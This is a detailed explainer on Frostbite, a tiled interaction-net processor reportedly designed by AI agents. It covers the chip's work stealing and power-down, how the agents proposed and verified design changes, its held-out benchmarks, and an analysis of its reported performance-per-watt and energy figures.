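| 4 | 2 + 1, third and last interaction | Takes the second interaction of the top Add from A |
| 5 | Powered down | Top Add, second interaction |
| 6 | Powered down | Top Add, third interaction |
| 7 | Powered down | Top Add, fourth and last interaction |

The two tiles need seven steps. One tile would need nine, and unlimited tiles with instant transfers would need five. Only the first transfer saved time. If B had powered down after step 3, A would have run the rest of the top Add itself and still finished in step 7. The second transfer used energy to move nodes between tiles for no gain, but B had no way to predict that when it ran out of work.

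Moving a pair from A to B can also leave wires between the tiles, because the nodes' auxiliary ports may lead to nodes that are still in A. A later interaction on B may have to change a port in A's memory, which takes a message and some coordination over the shared wire. The benefit of local memory therefore depends on how often tiles take work from each other. Taking the oldest pair first, as HVM2 does, would help keep transfers rare.

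Taking work only from neighbours keeps the wires short and means a tile never has to search the whole chip, but work spreads slowly. Suppose a program begins with one active pair in a corner tile, and a tile's neighbours are those directly above, below, left and right of it. Work can reach 3 tiles after one transfer, 6 after two and 10 after three, but it takes six transfers to reach all 16. If each transfer took ten cycles, the far corner would stay idle for at least the first 60 cycles. That delay would be negligible in a program that runs for a millisecond, which is 500,000 cycles at 500 MHz, but it could be a noticeable part of the running time in the five-queens search, which has a critical path of 262 steps.

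A central scheduler could send work straight to the far corner, but it would need up-to-date information about every tile. As the grid grew, it would have to handle more messages and send them over longer wires. That would probably be manageable with 16 tiles, so doing without a central scheduler should help mainly in much larger grids.

Idle tiles will be common even in fairly parallel programs. The five-queens search averages about 12 ready interactions per step, so at least four of the 16 tiles would be idle on average. How much energy an idle tile saves depends on how it powers down. The simplest method is to stop its clock. Its circuits then stop switching, its memory keeps its contents, and it can restart almost at once, but current still leaks through its transistors. Cutting the power stops the leakage too, but it erases any memory that loses power, and the tile takes longer to wake.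 An idle tile may still hold nodes of the net, so Frostbite would have to keep at least that memory powered or move the nodes elsewhere first. A powered-down tile also needs something to wake it, most likely a signal from a neighbour with work to spare.

### Frostbite beside a conventional processor

| | Conventional processor | Frostbite |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | An instruction | An interaction |
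| How dependencies are found | The core checks registers and addresses as the program runs | The wires of the net show them |
| Where data lives | Registers, then shared memory behind coherent caches | Small local memories, then L3 cache nodes |
| How work is shared out | Programmers create threads, and the operating system assigns them to cores | Idle tiles take active pairs from their neighbours |
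| What idle hardware does | Waits, or sleeps when the operating system has no thread for it | Powers down when no neighbour has work to spare |
| What software runs | Existing programs for its instruction set | Programs written in Vine |

The two columns differ less in practice. Modern conventional cores also stop the clock in idle parts, often for only a few cycles at a time. Many parallel programs on ordinary processors use work stealing, through a software library that divides the work into small tasks. Frostbite's tasks can be much smaller. Handing over a task in software typically takes tens or hundreds of instructions, too many to be worthwhile for a single interaction.

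### Software and release plans

Existing x86 and Arm programs do not run on Frostbite. TechSpot reports that its programs are in Vine, from Tendrils Compute, a startup in Cambridge. Earlier in 2026, an AI agent from another startup, Verkor.io, designed a processor in 12 hours, but that processor used RISC-V, so software for it already existed.

A new compiler would solve only part of the problem. C++ programs often have several pointers to the same data, which linearity rules out. A compiler could handle this by treating all of memory as a single value that every load and store receives and passes on. The program would give the right answers, but it would lose most of its parallelism because its memory accesses would happen one at a time. To recover that parallelism, the compiler would face the same obstacle as when reordering loads and stores for an in-order core. Programs that make heavy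 use of shared data would probably need rewriting by hand to run well on Frostbite.

Architect Labs also plans an operating system, and one difficulty will be keeping programs separate. On a conventional core, the operating system can interrupt a program, save its registers and start another. On Frostbite, a program's active pairs may be spread over many tiles and mixed with those of other programs. To stop one program, the system would have to label every pair with the program it belongs to or reserve certain tiles for each program. Reserving tiles is simpler, but a program then can't use idle tiles outside its share.

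The next release will be an online playground where anyone can run programs on Frostbite, according to TechSpot. It will use an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose logic and wiring can be reconfigured after manufacture. An FPGA loaded with Frostbite's RTL behaves like the real design cycle by cycle, though usually at a much lower clock rate. Outsiders could test whether programs give the right answers and, if the playground shows cycle counts, calculate how long they would take at 500 MHz. They couldn't check the power or area figures, because a circuit takes far more of both on an FPGA than on a chip made for it.

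The company also intends to release the RTL and the instruction set, which would be more useful for checking its efficiency figures. Other engineers could then run the design and an in-order core of their choice through their own synthesis and layout tools, and estimate the power of both in the same way. Their results would still be pre-silicon. Faisal reports that Architect Labs acknowledges it would take several tapeout loops to match its figures to real silicon. In each loop, the company would send a finished layout to a factory (the tapeout), wait months for chips, measure them, and correct the design or the power model.

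## Which design choices the AI agents made

People at Architect Labs chose the test programs, and AI agents tried to design a processor that would run them efficiently. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a compiler or a circuit simulator, so it can try something, read the result and try again. Architect Labs says it designed Frostbite with "zero architectural priors", which is probably true in the sense that nobody gave the agents a processor design to start from. But most of Frostbite's main parts existed before the project began, so the design is not independent of earlier work.

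### From test programs to a single concept

The team chose programs of five kinds, grouped by how they expose their work, which largely determines how much of it a machine can do at once. It split each kind between the search set, which the agents could use for tuning, and the held-out set.

| Kind of program | Search set | Programs in the held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent pieces | Matrix multiplication, sparse matrix multiplication, ChaCha20 encryption | 3 |
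| Rounds of parallel work | Fast Fourier transform, binomial | 5 |
| Long sequential chains | Biquad audio filter, SHA-256 | 2 |
| Branches that depend on the data | JSON parsing | 2 |
| Recursion | Merge sort, n-queens | 3 |

Five of the held-out programs were added later and have more practical uses. They include LZ4 decompression and a Kalman filter, which estimates quantities such as a vehicle's position from noisy sensor readings.

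Half of the search set is in the first two rows, where a lot of work is available at once. Only one program in the set was chosen for its data-dependent branches, which are very common in software like web browsers and compilers. A search over these programs was likely to favour a parallel design. By sorting programs by the work they expose, the team also treated processor design as a problem of finding parallelism, which is the problem interaction nets address. The team may not have meant this as a hint, but it probably narrowed the search.

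The agents then read research papers and existing benchmarks, and built simple Python models to compare ideas. A model at this stage might count the additions and memory reads in a program and multiply each count by an estimated energy. Reading even a small on-chip memory takes far more energy than an addition, so if a program had as many reads as additions, an idea that avoided half the reads would look almost twice as efficient. The model doesn't describe any circuits, so if avoiding those reads required extra circuits that hadn't been designed yet, it would leave out the energy they use.

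The agents settled on interaction nets and wrote a 141-page PDF covering the programming model, the runtime and the main blocks of the chip. Architect Labs deleted the PDF after the agents generated the first RTL, because many of its numbers were far off. Some were physically impossible, according to TechSpot. Deleting it was sensible, since an agent that found it later might have treated the old numbers as requirements.

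The errors cast some doubt on the choice of concept, because the agents picked interaction nets using estimates from the same stage of the project. Better estimates might have ranked the candidates differently, but the project had only one concept left by the time the first RTL revealed the errors. Good final results would therefore show that interaction nets can work well in hardware, but not that they were the best option the agents considered.

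### ASL and Arcmodel

Faisal reports that the team built its own specification language, ASL, to keep the agents from drifting into ambiguous English. Frostbite's system model, Arcmodel, is written in ASL.

The sentence "an idle tile takes work from a neighbour" leaves out which neighbour the tile tries first, which active pair it takes, and what happens when two idle tiles try the same neighbour at once. One agent might write RTL that always gives priority to the tile to the north, while another writes a test that requires the two tiles to take turns. The test would fail even though both agents had followed the sentence. A human team would settle this in a conversation, and everyone would remember the answer. Agents often start a task with no memory of earlier ones, so the answer has to be in the specification.

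A specification language has a fixed grammar and exact meanings, like a programming language, so the writer has to choose one meaning for each statement, and software can check the specification for gaps and contradictions. Arm already defines its instruction set in such a language, also called ASL, and RISC-V has a formal model in one called Sail. Both describe what each instruction must do. A system model also has to cover how the parts of a chip work together, including the tiles, the memories and the links between them.

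### How the agents proposed and tested changes

After the first version of the RTL, swarms of agents proposed changes in parallel and tested each one on a fast software model of the whole chip, TechSpot reports. The model was presumably Arcmodel or something generated from it. Each agent worked in its own worktree, a separate working copy of the project, so its changes didn't affect the other agents' files and could later be merged or discarded.

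The speed of the model matters because simulating RTL is slow. If a test program takes 500,000 cycles, a simulator that runs 1,000 cycles of RTL per second would need more than eight minutes to finish it, while a software model that runs a million cycles per second would need half a second. Testing each proposed change on a search set of ten such programs would take 83 minutes with the simulator and five seconds with the model.

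Architect Labs considered 58 design ideas and kept 37, according to Faisal. That is 64%, a high rate for untested ideas, so the 58 may already have been filtered. If the first version had only matched the reference core, 37 changes that each raised performance per watt by 4.2% would have brought it to 4.59 times that of the reference core. Nobody outside the company knows how the first version performed, and the real improvements must have varied in size. Still, the reported advantage may come as much from many small improvements as from interaction nets.

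The gains from separate changes don't always multiply like this. Suppose one agent enlarges each tile's local memory and another finds a way to store nodes in less space. Each change might halve accesses to the L3 cache nodes when tested alone. Together they might reduce accesses little more than either does alone, because the remaining accesses are for data that tiles have to exchange anyway. Agents working in parallel would miss this unless they retested the changes after merging them.

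A search like this also tends to exploit errors in the model. If ten of the proposed changes had no effect, but the model wrongly estimated a 2% gain from each, the agents would keep all ten and the model would show a 22% improvement that doesn't exist. Power estimates from the finished layout would remove most such errors, because they are based on actual gates and wires. The design could still be biased towards the search set, because a change that helps the ten programs in that set and slightly harms most others would pass every test the agents could run.

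The project ended with ablations, in which researchers remove one feature at a time and measure how much worse the design gets. Ablations help show which of the 37 changes mattered, but they are less useful for judging the choice of interaction nets, because removing that computing model would leave nothing to run.

### Verification and formal proof

Architect Labs says its AI agents both designed Frostbite and verified it, which means checking that the circuit does what its specification requires.

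Engineers usually check a circuit by simulating it on many inputs and comparing the results with the right answers, but this can't cover every case. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Formal verification turns the circuit and the required property into logical formulas, and a program searches for any input that would break the property. If the program proves that no such input exists, the property holds in every case.

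The company had built its own formal verification engine by the time of Redwood, its previous chip, according to 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), a Chinese news report. It used the engine alongside commercial tools and FPGA tests. The tests exercised more than 95% of the code in every block, and the company found no bugs when it moved the first RTL from simulation to the FPGA.

Proofs would be most valuable for Frostbite's transfers between tiles. When an idle tile takes an active pair from another tile, exactly one of the two must rewrite it. If both do, the net ends up with extra nodes, and if neither does, part of the program never finishes. Two tiles that rewrite neighbouring pairs at the same time must also preserve the wire between those pairs. Such bugs may appear only when several messages arrive in a particular order, which simulation can easily miss.

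If an agent misunderstands how a transfer should work and then writes both the circuit and the property to be proved, the proof can succeed even though the chip is wrong. This is another reason to have a precise specification that people can read. A proof that Frostbite gives correct answers also would not show how much energy it uses to get them.

### Where each feature came from

| Feature | Origin | Earlier examples |
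|---|---|---|
| Test programs | People | Several follow the SPLASH-2 benchmark |
| ASL | People | Arm's ASL, Sail |
| Interaction nets | Existing work | Lafont's 1990 paper |
| Vine | Existing work | In public use since 2024 |
| Grid of tiles | Existing work | Many chips over several decades |
| Work stealing between tiles | Existing technique that nobody asked the agents to use | HVM2 and many software libraries |
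| Powering down idle tiles | Existing technique that nobody asked the agents to use | Most modern processors |
| Instruction set | Devised during the search | – |
| Circuits for interactions, and the 37 changes | Mostly devised during the search | Some probably adapt known methods |

TechSpot singles out the work sharing and the power-down as features nobody had requested, so the agents chose them, but they didn't invent them. Work stealing was well known by the 1990s, and an agent that read about interaction nets would very likely have come across it in HVM2. Combining it with a power-down has a precedent too, since software libraries often put a thread to sleep after it has failed several times to find work. The search also rewarded performance per watt, and turning off idle circuits is one of the most reliable ways to improve that.

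The agents may have invented the hardware that does this with low enough overhead to be worthwhile for tasks as small as a few interactions. Architect Labs says it was surprised to find new hardware implementations and runtime features that people would have had difficulty designing. This claim is plausible, and other engineers could judge how new the designs are if the company releases the RTL, as it plans to.

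### Was Frostbite designed without priors?

The idea of building a processor around interaction nets was also public before Frostbite. By April 2025, a developer called nilscrm had posted a plan to work full-time on computer architectures designed around interaction nets, and mentioned an endorsement from Victor Taelin, who created HVM2. Tendrils Compute, the startup behind Vine, has the same aim. f4.fund describes it as designing a general-purpose architecture that scales to thousands of cores and uses interaction nets for locality and parallelism. Architect Labs gives the same two advantages for Frostbite.

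Frostbite depends on Vine, a programming language from Tendrils, a company that plans to build a competing processor. On 10 November 2026, eight days before the Frostbite announcement, Tendrils announced that it had raised $30 million from investors led by the venture capital firm Benchmark and including the UK's Sovereign AI Fund. Nexithon Technologies' *Tendrils Raised $30M to Redo the CPU* (2026) reports that the company had four people and a programming language but no chip. The funding news almost certainly came too late to influence Frostbite's concept, but Vine was available early enough to do so. Architect Labs also recommends an essay by Tendrils on why interaction nets suit hardware.

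None of this shows that the agents copied a design. There was no Tendrils chip to copy, and an argument that interaction nets suit hardware does not provide a working layout. But the agents did not have to discover that idea themselves. They read research papers during the project, and their underlying language models had almost certainly learned about interaction nets, tiled processors and work stealing in training. The phrase "zero architectural priors" makes sense only if it means that people did not tell the agents which architecture to build.

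Human architects also work from existing ideas. Google's neural-network processors were a major advance even though they use systolic arrays, which researchers described in the late 1970s. The agents also had many other unusual ideas to choose from. Dataflow machines, for example, start each instruction when its inputs arrive, and researchers built several in the 1970s and 1980s. Choosing an obscure model from this literature, matching it with a suitable memory system and working out the details is real design work. If the agents did it with little help, the result is impressive even though the ideas were old.

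It is harder to judge how much help the agents had. The team deleted the 141-page document and built ASL, so people were making some decisions well after they had chosen the programs. The best evidence of the agents' independence would be a log of every human instruction and every concept the agents rejected, with their reasons. Repeating the exploration several times would also help show how much the choice of interaction nets owed to chance. If the agents chose them every time, the test programs or the models' training probably pushed them strongly in that direction.

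### Redwood and VerCore

Two other projects from 2026 gave AI systems much less freedom. Architect Labs announced Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models, on 27 August. Two human architects wrote its specification, and the company's AI system designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. According to *Redwood* (2026), the company's paper, people did not intervene below the level of that specification. The AI system wrote the RTL, the tests, the formal proofs and the firmware. When the architects changed the specification, the system could usually rebuild and recheck the hardware within 48 hours.

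Redwood runs language models on an FPGA at 250 MHz. Based on measurements from the FPGA, Architect Labs projects that a version made in Samsung's 8 nm process would have 3.4 times the performance per watt of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". This comparison differs too much from Frostbite's to rank the two chips. But people specified Redwood's architecture, and its projected gain is similar in size to Frostbite's, so a large pre-silicon gain is not by itself evidence that agents found a better architecture.

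Verkor.io's agent, Design Conductor, worked from a much shorter document when it designed the VerCore processor. It turned 219 words written by the company's engineers into a complete layout in 12 hours. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes Design Conductor as a harness, software that directs language models through a task, rather than a model itself. According to Tom's Hardware, VerCore has a five-stage pipeline that issues one instruction at a time, in order, and meets its timing at 1.48 GHz in a 7 nm design kit.

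| Project | What people supplied | What the AI system worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood | An architectural specification by two architects | RTL, tests, proofs, firmware and drivers |
| VerCore | 219 words describing a RISC-V core | Circuit details, RTL and layout |
| Frostbite | Test programs and a specification language | Computing model, instruction set, RTL and layout |

A short specification can still settle many design choices. The term "RISC-V" refers to a manual of several hundred pages that defines what every instruction must do. VerCore's five stages (fetch, decode, execute, memory and writeback) are also the standard example in computer architecture textbooks, so most of the big decisions in its design had well-known answers. Frostbite's agents, by contrast, had to choose what an instruction should be before they could design a circuit to run it.

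That freedom also made their work harder to check. Verkor tested VerCore against Spike, the reference simulator for RISC-V, which others had written and used for years. A new instruction set has no such simulator, so Frostbite's agents had to test the hardware against a model from their own project. They could still compare the output of a program like SHA-256 with the known answer.

Interaction nets allow a stricter check than comparing outputs, because every complete run of a net takes the same number of interactions. If Frostbite uses the same rewriting rules as Vine's software runtime, an outsider could run a program on both and compare the interaction counts. Any difference would reveal a bug, even one that didn't affect the program's output.

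## The reported measurements and the core they were set against

Architect Labs measured Frostbite's efficiency by comparing one quad (0.792 mm²) with one conventional core. The conventional core is slightly larger, at 0.895 mm², according to Faisal. Matching the two by area is reasonable, although it means comparing four processing units with one.

The quad's area includes its four L3 cache nodes. For a fair comparison, the 0.895 mm² should also include the caches that the reference core needs to run at its normal speed. It probably does, because a small in-order core without an L2 cache should be much smaller than that in a 7 nm process.

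### A superscalar core that runs instructions in order

Architect Labs calls the reference core a "modern, silicon-proven superscalar CPU". ITBear's *AI自研CPU架构Frostbite 模拟能效达4.59倍* (2026), the fullest press account of the results, describes it as a dual-issue, in-order core, and Downing's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (2026) also calls it in-order.

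Both descriptions can be true. Any dual-issue core is superscalar, whether or not it can reorder instructions. Intel's first Pentium, from 1993, was both superscalar and in-order. "Modern" can also be accurate, since Arm still designs new in-order cores for phones. But the large out-of-order cores in laptops and servers are also modern and superscalar, and many readers of the announcement probably pictured one of those. TechSpot gives a better idea of the reference core by comparing it to the small cores that phones use for light background tasks.

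"Silicon-proven" means that someone has manufactured the core and it works, not that Architect Labs took the core's power from measurements of a real chip. Estimating the power of both designs with the same tools would arguably be fairer, because some of the errors would cancel.

The company cites legal reasons for not naming the core. The most likely reason is a licence agreement, since firms that license processor designs often restrict what customers can publish about the designs' performance. Without the name, outsiders can't look up the core's usual speed and power to check whether it performed normally in the test.

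A small in-order core is easy to beat on speed, but often hard to beat on performance per watt. A 4.59-fold gain over an efficient small core would usually be more impressive than the same gain over a large desktop core.

Architect Labs plans to compare Frostbite with larger out-of-order cores, and to compare bigger grids of tiles with multicore processors that have large caches. ITBear expects the company to run those tests in the coming months, using standard benchmark suites such as SPEC, based on full applications, and PARSEC, made up of parallel programs.

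### The 25 test programs

The table lists all 25 programs in the company's five groups.

| Group | Search set (10) | Held-out set (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Matrix multiplication, ChaCha20 encryption, sparse matrix multiplication | Two-dimensional convolution, radix sort, principal component analysis |
| Staged | Fast Fourier transform, binomial | Longest common subsequence, breadth-first search, "emeans" (probably k-means clustering), LU solve, finite element analysis |
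| Sequential | Biquad audio filter, SHA-256 | Huffman coding, Kalman filter |
| Branching | JSON parsing | Random forest, LZ4 decompression |
| Recursive | Merge sort, n-queens | Quicksort, k-d tree, Fibonacci |

The held-out programs include two-dimensional convolution, a basic operation in image processing that replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data varies most. LU solve solves a system of linear equations, and finite element analysis estimates quantities such as the stresses in a bridge by dividing it into small pieces. A random forest makes a prediction by combining the outputs of many decision trees, and a k-d tree organises points in space so that a program can find nearby ones quickly.

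Each of these small programs does one job. Three of the methods (the Fourier transform, radix sort and LU) follow the SPLASH-2 benchmark but run at a sixty-fourth of its size, because Architect Labs considered the regular sizes unsuitable for exploratory work.

### Performance per watt

ITBear reports the averages for each set and the highest and lowest results for a single program. Dividing 1 by each ratio gives the fraction of the reference core's energy that a quad needs for the same work.

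| Programs | Performance per watt (reference core = 1) | Energy for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional convolution, the highest | 23.12 | 4% |
| Search set | 6.02 | 17% |
| All 25 programs | 4.59 | 22% |
| Held-out set | 3.83 | 26% |
| Fibonacci, the lowest | 1.15 | 87% |

The averages are geometric means. The geometric mean of 25 ratios is the 25th root of their product. It is the usual choice for ratios because it treats gains and losses evenly. If a design were four times as efficient as another on one program and a quarter as efficient on a second, the geometric mean would be 1, while the ordinary average would be 2.125. The three published means are consistent, since ten programs averaging 6.02 and fifteen averaging 3.83 give 4.59 overall.

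The held-out mean of 3.83 is the better guide to how Frostbite would do on a new program of a similar kind, because the agents could not tune the design on the held-out programs. This mean depends somewhat on convolution, the best result. Without convolution, the held-out mean falls to about 3.4 and the overall mean to about 4.3. But removing only the best result biases the mean downward. If Fibonacci, the lowest result, is also removed, the mean of the other 13 held-out programs is about 3.7, close to the published figure.

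The search set's mean is 1.57 times that of the held-out set. Tuning probably accounts for some of the gap. The mix of the five program groups doesn't seem to contribute, because parallel and staged programs make up about half of each set. Individual programs vary so much that chance could also produce a gap like this. If the spread is estimated from the highest and lowest results, a random split of the 25 programs into sets of ten and fifteen would give a gap at least this large roughly one time in six, even without tuning. Results for all 25 programs would allow a better estimate.

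### The highest and lowest results

Convolution suits Frostbite well because the output pixels can be computed independently and in parallel, and each needs only a small patch of the image, so most of the data can stay close to the tile that uses it. But convolution also runs well on a conventional core, because the loops are regular, the branches are easy to predict, and a good compiler can keep many of the values in registers. A 23-fold gain is therefore surprisingly large, and it may partly reflect how well the program was written and compiled for the reference core.

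Fibonacci is at the other extreme, even though it has plenty of parallelism. The program calculates a Fibonacci number by calling itself for the two previous numbers and adding the results. The two calls are independent, and each makes two more, so there is soon more work available than four tiles can handle.

The more likely problem is that each call does so little work. A conventional core needs perhaps ten or twenty instructions for the test, the addition and the call handling, and its data fits easily in the L1 cache. An interaction net has to build the nodes of a new copy of the function for every call and then take them apart. If each call took 15 instructions on the reference core and 15 interactions on Frostbite, a ratio of 1.15 would mean that an average interaction used 87% as much energy as an average instruction. The real counts are probably different, but the result suggests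 that Frostbite saves little energy on programs that consist mostly of function calls.

The gap between these two programs also makes the average a less reliable guide to the gain a particular user would see. Someone who mainly processes images might see a gain much larger than 4.59, while someone whose software makes many small recursive calls might see almost none.

### How much faster the quad is, and how much power it draws

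Architect Labs reports 8.77 times the performance per area, in addition to its figures for performance per watt. The quad's speed and power can be estimated from these figures and the two areas. The company did not report the estimates below, which assume that both ratios use the same running times, the same 25 programs and the areas that Faisal gives.

Multiplying the performance-per-area ratio by the relative area gives the relative speed:

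8.77 × 0.792 / 0.895 ≈ 7.8

Dividing the relative speed by the performance-per-watt ratio gives the relative power:

7.76 / 4.59 ≈ 1.7

On average, then, the quad is about 7.8 times as fast as the reference core and draws about 1.7 times the power. These steps are valid because the averages are geometric means, which, unlike ordinary averages, multiply and divide in the same way as single ratios.

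Suppose, for illustration, that the reference core runs a program 1,000 times a second and draws 50 milliwatts.

| | Reference core | Quad | Quad relative to reference core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area (mm²) | 0.895 | 0.792 | 0.88 |
| Runs per second | 1,000 | 7,760 | 7.76 |
| Power (milliwatts) | 50 | 84.5 | 1.69 |
| Runs per joule | 20,000 | 91,800 | 4.59 |
| Runs per second per mm² | 1,117 | 9,800 | 8.77 |

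Almost all the advantage in performance per area comes from speed. If the quad were as fast as the reference core, its smaller area would give it just 1.13 times the performance per area. The gain in performance per watt also comes from speed, since the quad draws more power than the reference core but finishes much sooner. Each tile would be nearly twice as fast as the whole reference core, which is a lot for a small circuit running at 500 MHz.

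A quad also draws about 1.9 times as much power per square millimetre (8.77 divided by 4.59), so it produces more heat for its size. That is unlikely to matter for one quad, but it could make a chip with hundreds of them harder to cool.

Someone who didn't need the extra speed could trade it for lower energy use by reducing the voltage. At a 20% lower voltage, a quad would use 36% less switching energy and could still be much faster than the reference core. If switching accounted for all of its power, its performance per watt would rise from 4.59 to about 7.2 times that of the reference core running at its original voltage. Leakage would make the real gain smaller. The reference core could also run at a lower voltage, but it would then be even slower.

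The speed estimate depends on the clock rate. If the company calculated performance per area at the 800 MHz reached in synthesis but performance per watt at the final layout's 500 MHz, the quad in its final layout would be about 4.9 times as fast as the reference core and draw only about 6% more power. Its performance per area would be 5.5 times the reference core's, rather than 8.77 times. The company more likely used the final layout for both figures, but confirming this would require the clock rates used for each, including the reference core's.

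The published figures for single programs cover only performance per watt. Fibonacci was the quad's worst result for efficiency, but if the quad drew its average power on that program, it would still run it about 1.9 times as fast as the reference core.

### How accurate the power estimates are

ITBear reports that the agents' power estimates were at first off by nearly 250%, and that automated refinement brought the error below 5%. With an error of 250%, the estimate for a circuit that draws 100 milliwatts could be 350 milliwatts.

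The 5% presumably describes how closely a fast power model matches a detailed analysis of the finished circuit, so the error compared with a real chip could be larger. If the quad's power estimate were off by up to 5% and the reference core's were exact, the true ratio would be between about 4.4 and 4.8. For the advantage to disappear, the quad would have to draw 4.59 times its estimated power, a very large error for an analysis based on a complete layout.

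Errors distort the comparison only if they affect one design more than the other. If the tools underestimated the power of every memory by 20%, and memory took the same share of power in both designs, the ratio would stay the same. But Frostbite has circuits that hand out work and a network that connects its tiles, and the reference core, running alone, needs neither. If the model underestimated the energy those parts use, Frostbite would look more efficient than it is.

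According to ITBear, the agents kept a change only after implementing it as a circuit and measuring its power. This guarded against changes that looked good only on Arcmodel, which runs about 200 times as fast as a simulation of the RTL.

### Ablations

Faisal, TechSpot and ITBear report no results from the ablations at the end of the project. Those results could be more informative than more benchmarks, because the published ratios combine the effects of the computing model, the local memory and the four tiles.

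Running the programs on a single tile, with the other three completely powered down, would help show where the efficiency comes from. If that tile still did four times as much work per joule as the reference core, most of the efficiency would come from how a tile computes and stores data. If it did only one and a half times as much, the gain would depend heavily on using several tiles at once, perhaps because the energy used by the L3 nodes and by the circuits that stay on throughout a run is then spread over more work.

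A second test could make the tiles store all their nodes in L3 instead of in their own memories. The number of interactions would stay the same, so the extra energy used would be the amount the local memories save. An even simpler test would be to turn off work stealing, which would probably slow down programs with irregular work, such as n-queens and quicksort, the most.

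## The case that explicit dependencies and local memory save energy

Architect Labs attributes Frostbite's efficiency to preserving information that conventional programs discard. A C++ compiler works out many of a program's dependencies, but the list of instructions it produces can't record most of them. An interaction net records them as wires. Architect Labs says this provides "multithreading for free", meaning the hardware can run independent work at the same time without threads, locks or out-of-order circuits. It says the net also gives every value a single owner, so data can stay in a small memory beside the tile that uses it, and the chip needs neither large caches nor the circuits that keep them coherent.

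This argument is serious because an addition uses only a small part of the energy of the instruction that performs it, so a design could save most of a core's energy without improving the arithmetic. But the company names Intel Xeon, AMD Zen and NVIDIA Vera as the processors that have these overheads, and all three are large multicore designs. It tested Frostbite against one small in-order core, which has much less of this overhead to remove.

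### Where the energy went

ITBear reports the company's energy breakdown for both designs, averaged over 20 programs. These are probably the test programs Architect Labs had before it added five more practical ones, so the breakdown may describe a slightly earlier version of the design.

The published values are percentages of each design's own total. To compare amounts, suppose the reference core uses 100 units of energy for a task. At 4.59 times the performance per watt, a quad would use 21.8 units for the same task.

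| Part | Reference core (units) | Quad (share of its total) | Quad (units) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 57 | 38% | 8.3 | 6.9 times |
| Fetching, decoding and issuing instructions | 27 | 6% | 1.3 | 21 times |
| On-chip network and scheduler | – | 26% | 5.7 | – |
| Everything else | 16 | 30% | 6.5 | 2.4 times |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 21.8 | 4.59 times |

The conversion is approximate because it applies the average gain on 25 programs to shares from 20. Still, the result appears to support the company's explanation, since memory accounts for 62% of the net saving and instruction handling for 33%.

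"Memory" may include instruction memory, though. In the small RISC-V processor from *Reducing Instruction-Fetch Energy*, instruction memory took 40.2% of the energy and data memory 16.6%, which also adds up to about 57%. If the reference core is similar, most of its memory energy goes to reading instructions, and keeping data close to the tiles can save only a small part of it.

Frostbite's own overhead, which consists of instruction handling, the network and the scheduler, uses 32% of its energy, compared with the 27% that the reference core uses for fetching, decoding and issuing. In absolute terms, this overhead is 7 units instead of 27. That is a reduction of 3.9 times, slightly less than the reduction in total energy.

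ITBear also reports that clock distribution takes 49% of the reference core's energy and 41% of the quad's. The listed shares would add up to more than 100% if clock distribution were a separate item, so the other rows must already include at least some of its energy. Clock energy falls from 49 units to 8.9 because the quad is about 7.8 times as fast and so runs for about an eighth of the time. While running, its clock draws about 1.4 times as much power as the reference core's.

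That makes the breakdown weaker evidence than it first appears. A memory's clock wiring uses energy for as long as the clock runs, and its transistors leak for as long as they have power, so finishing sooner reduces "memory" energy even if each read uses as much energy as before.

### What dependencies cost an in-order core

Before a dual-issue, in-order core issues two instructions together, it checks whether the second reads a register that the first writes. It also checks a small table of registers still waiting for results. A RISC-V register number has only five bits, so these checks compare a few dozen bits. They should take about as much energy as a 32-bit addition, which is well under 1% of the energy of a whole instruction, so removing them would not noticeably change the core's efficiency.

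The larger energy loss comes from waiting. In the six-instruction loop from the first section, the in-order core took 11 cycles to reach the last addition and the out-of-order core took 7. A design that found the independent loads from the wires of a net could save the same four cycles without reordering circuits. If clock energy is 49% of the total and grows with the number of cycles, saving four of the 11 cycles would cut energy by about 18% and give about 1.2 times the performance per watt.

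The real saving could be larger for programs that often wait for main memory, and smaller for programs that a compiler has already reordered well. Many cores also stop the clock in waiting circuits, which limits the saving. Even so, this is a better version of the company's argument than the one about out-of-order machinery, because it applies to the core the company used.

### What a single owner saves

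Removing cache coherence can't explain a 4.59-fold difference, because a core running alone causes almost no coherence traffic and has little coherence hardware to remove. Its caches might have two or three extra bits beside each 512-bit block of data to record whether another cache has a copy.

A plain local memory can use less energy than even a private cache. A cache can hold data from any address, so it stores a tag with each block to identify the block's address. In a typical four-way cache, a block can be in any of four places, so the cache compares four tags on each access, and often reads all four blocks at once and discards three. When the program or runtime already knows where the data is, a local memory reads only that location. Banakar and colleagues (2002) estimated in *Scratchpad Memory* that replacing a cache with this kind of memory cuts memory energy by 40% on average. A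 40% cut in all of the reference core's memory energy would save 23 of the 100 units, giving about 1.3 times the performance per watt.

If this saving and the one from shorter waits were independent, together they would give about 1.6 times the performance per watt, which would leave much of the reported gain unexplained.

The argument also assumes that data is in the tile that needs it. Single ownership lets the hardware safely keep a value in one tile's memory, but the next interaction that needs the value may happen in another tile. Frostbite's runtime or compiler has to keep connected nodes together, and how well it does so probably varies a lot between programs.

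### The energy needed for one pixel

The remaining possible explanation is that Frostbite uses less energy to handle instructions. A three-by-three convolution, in which each output pixel is a weighted sum of nine input pixels, can be used to estimate how much less it would have to use. If the weights stay in registers, a simple loop needs 9 loads, 9 multiplications, 8 additions, a store, and perhaps 3 instructions to manage the loop, for a total of 30 for each output pixel.

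*Computing's Energy Problem* (Horowitz, 2014) gives energy figures for a 45 nm process. An instruction takes about 70 pJ, including 25 pJ to read the instruction cache and 6 pJ to access registers. Reading 64 bits of data takes 20 pJ from a 32 KB cache or 10 pJ from an 8 KB cache, and a 32-bit multiplication takes 3.1 pJ.

| Item | Number | Energy each (pJ) | Total (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling instructions | 30 | 70 | 2,100 |
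| Reading pixels and storing the result, 32 KB cache | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Multiplying | 9 | 3.1 | 28 |
| Total | | | 2,328 |

The eight additions together use less than 1 pJ. Frostbite and the reference core would both use less energy in a 7 nm process, but the ratios should be similar.

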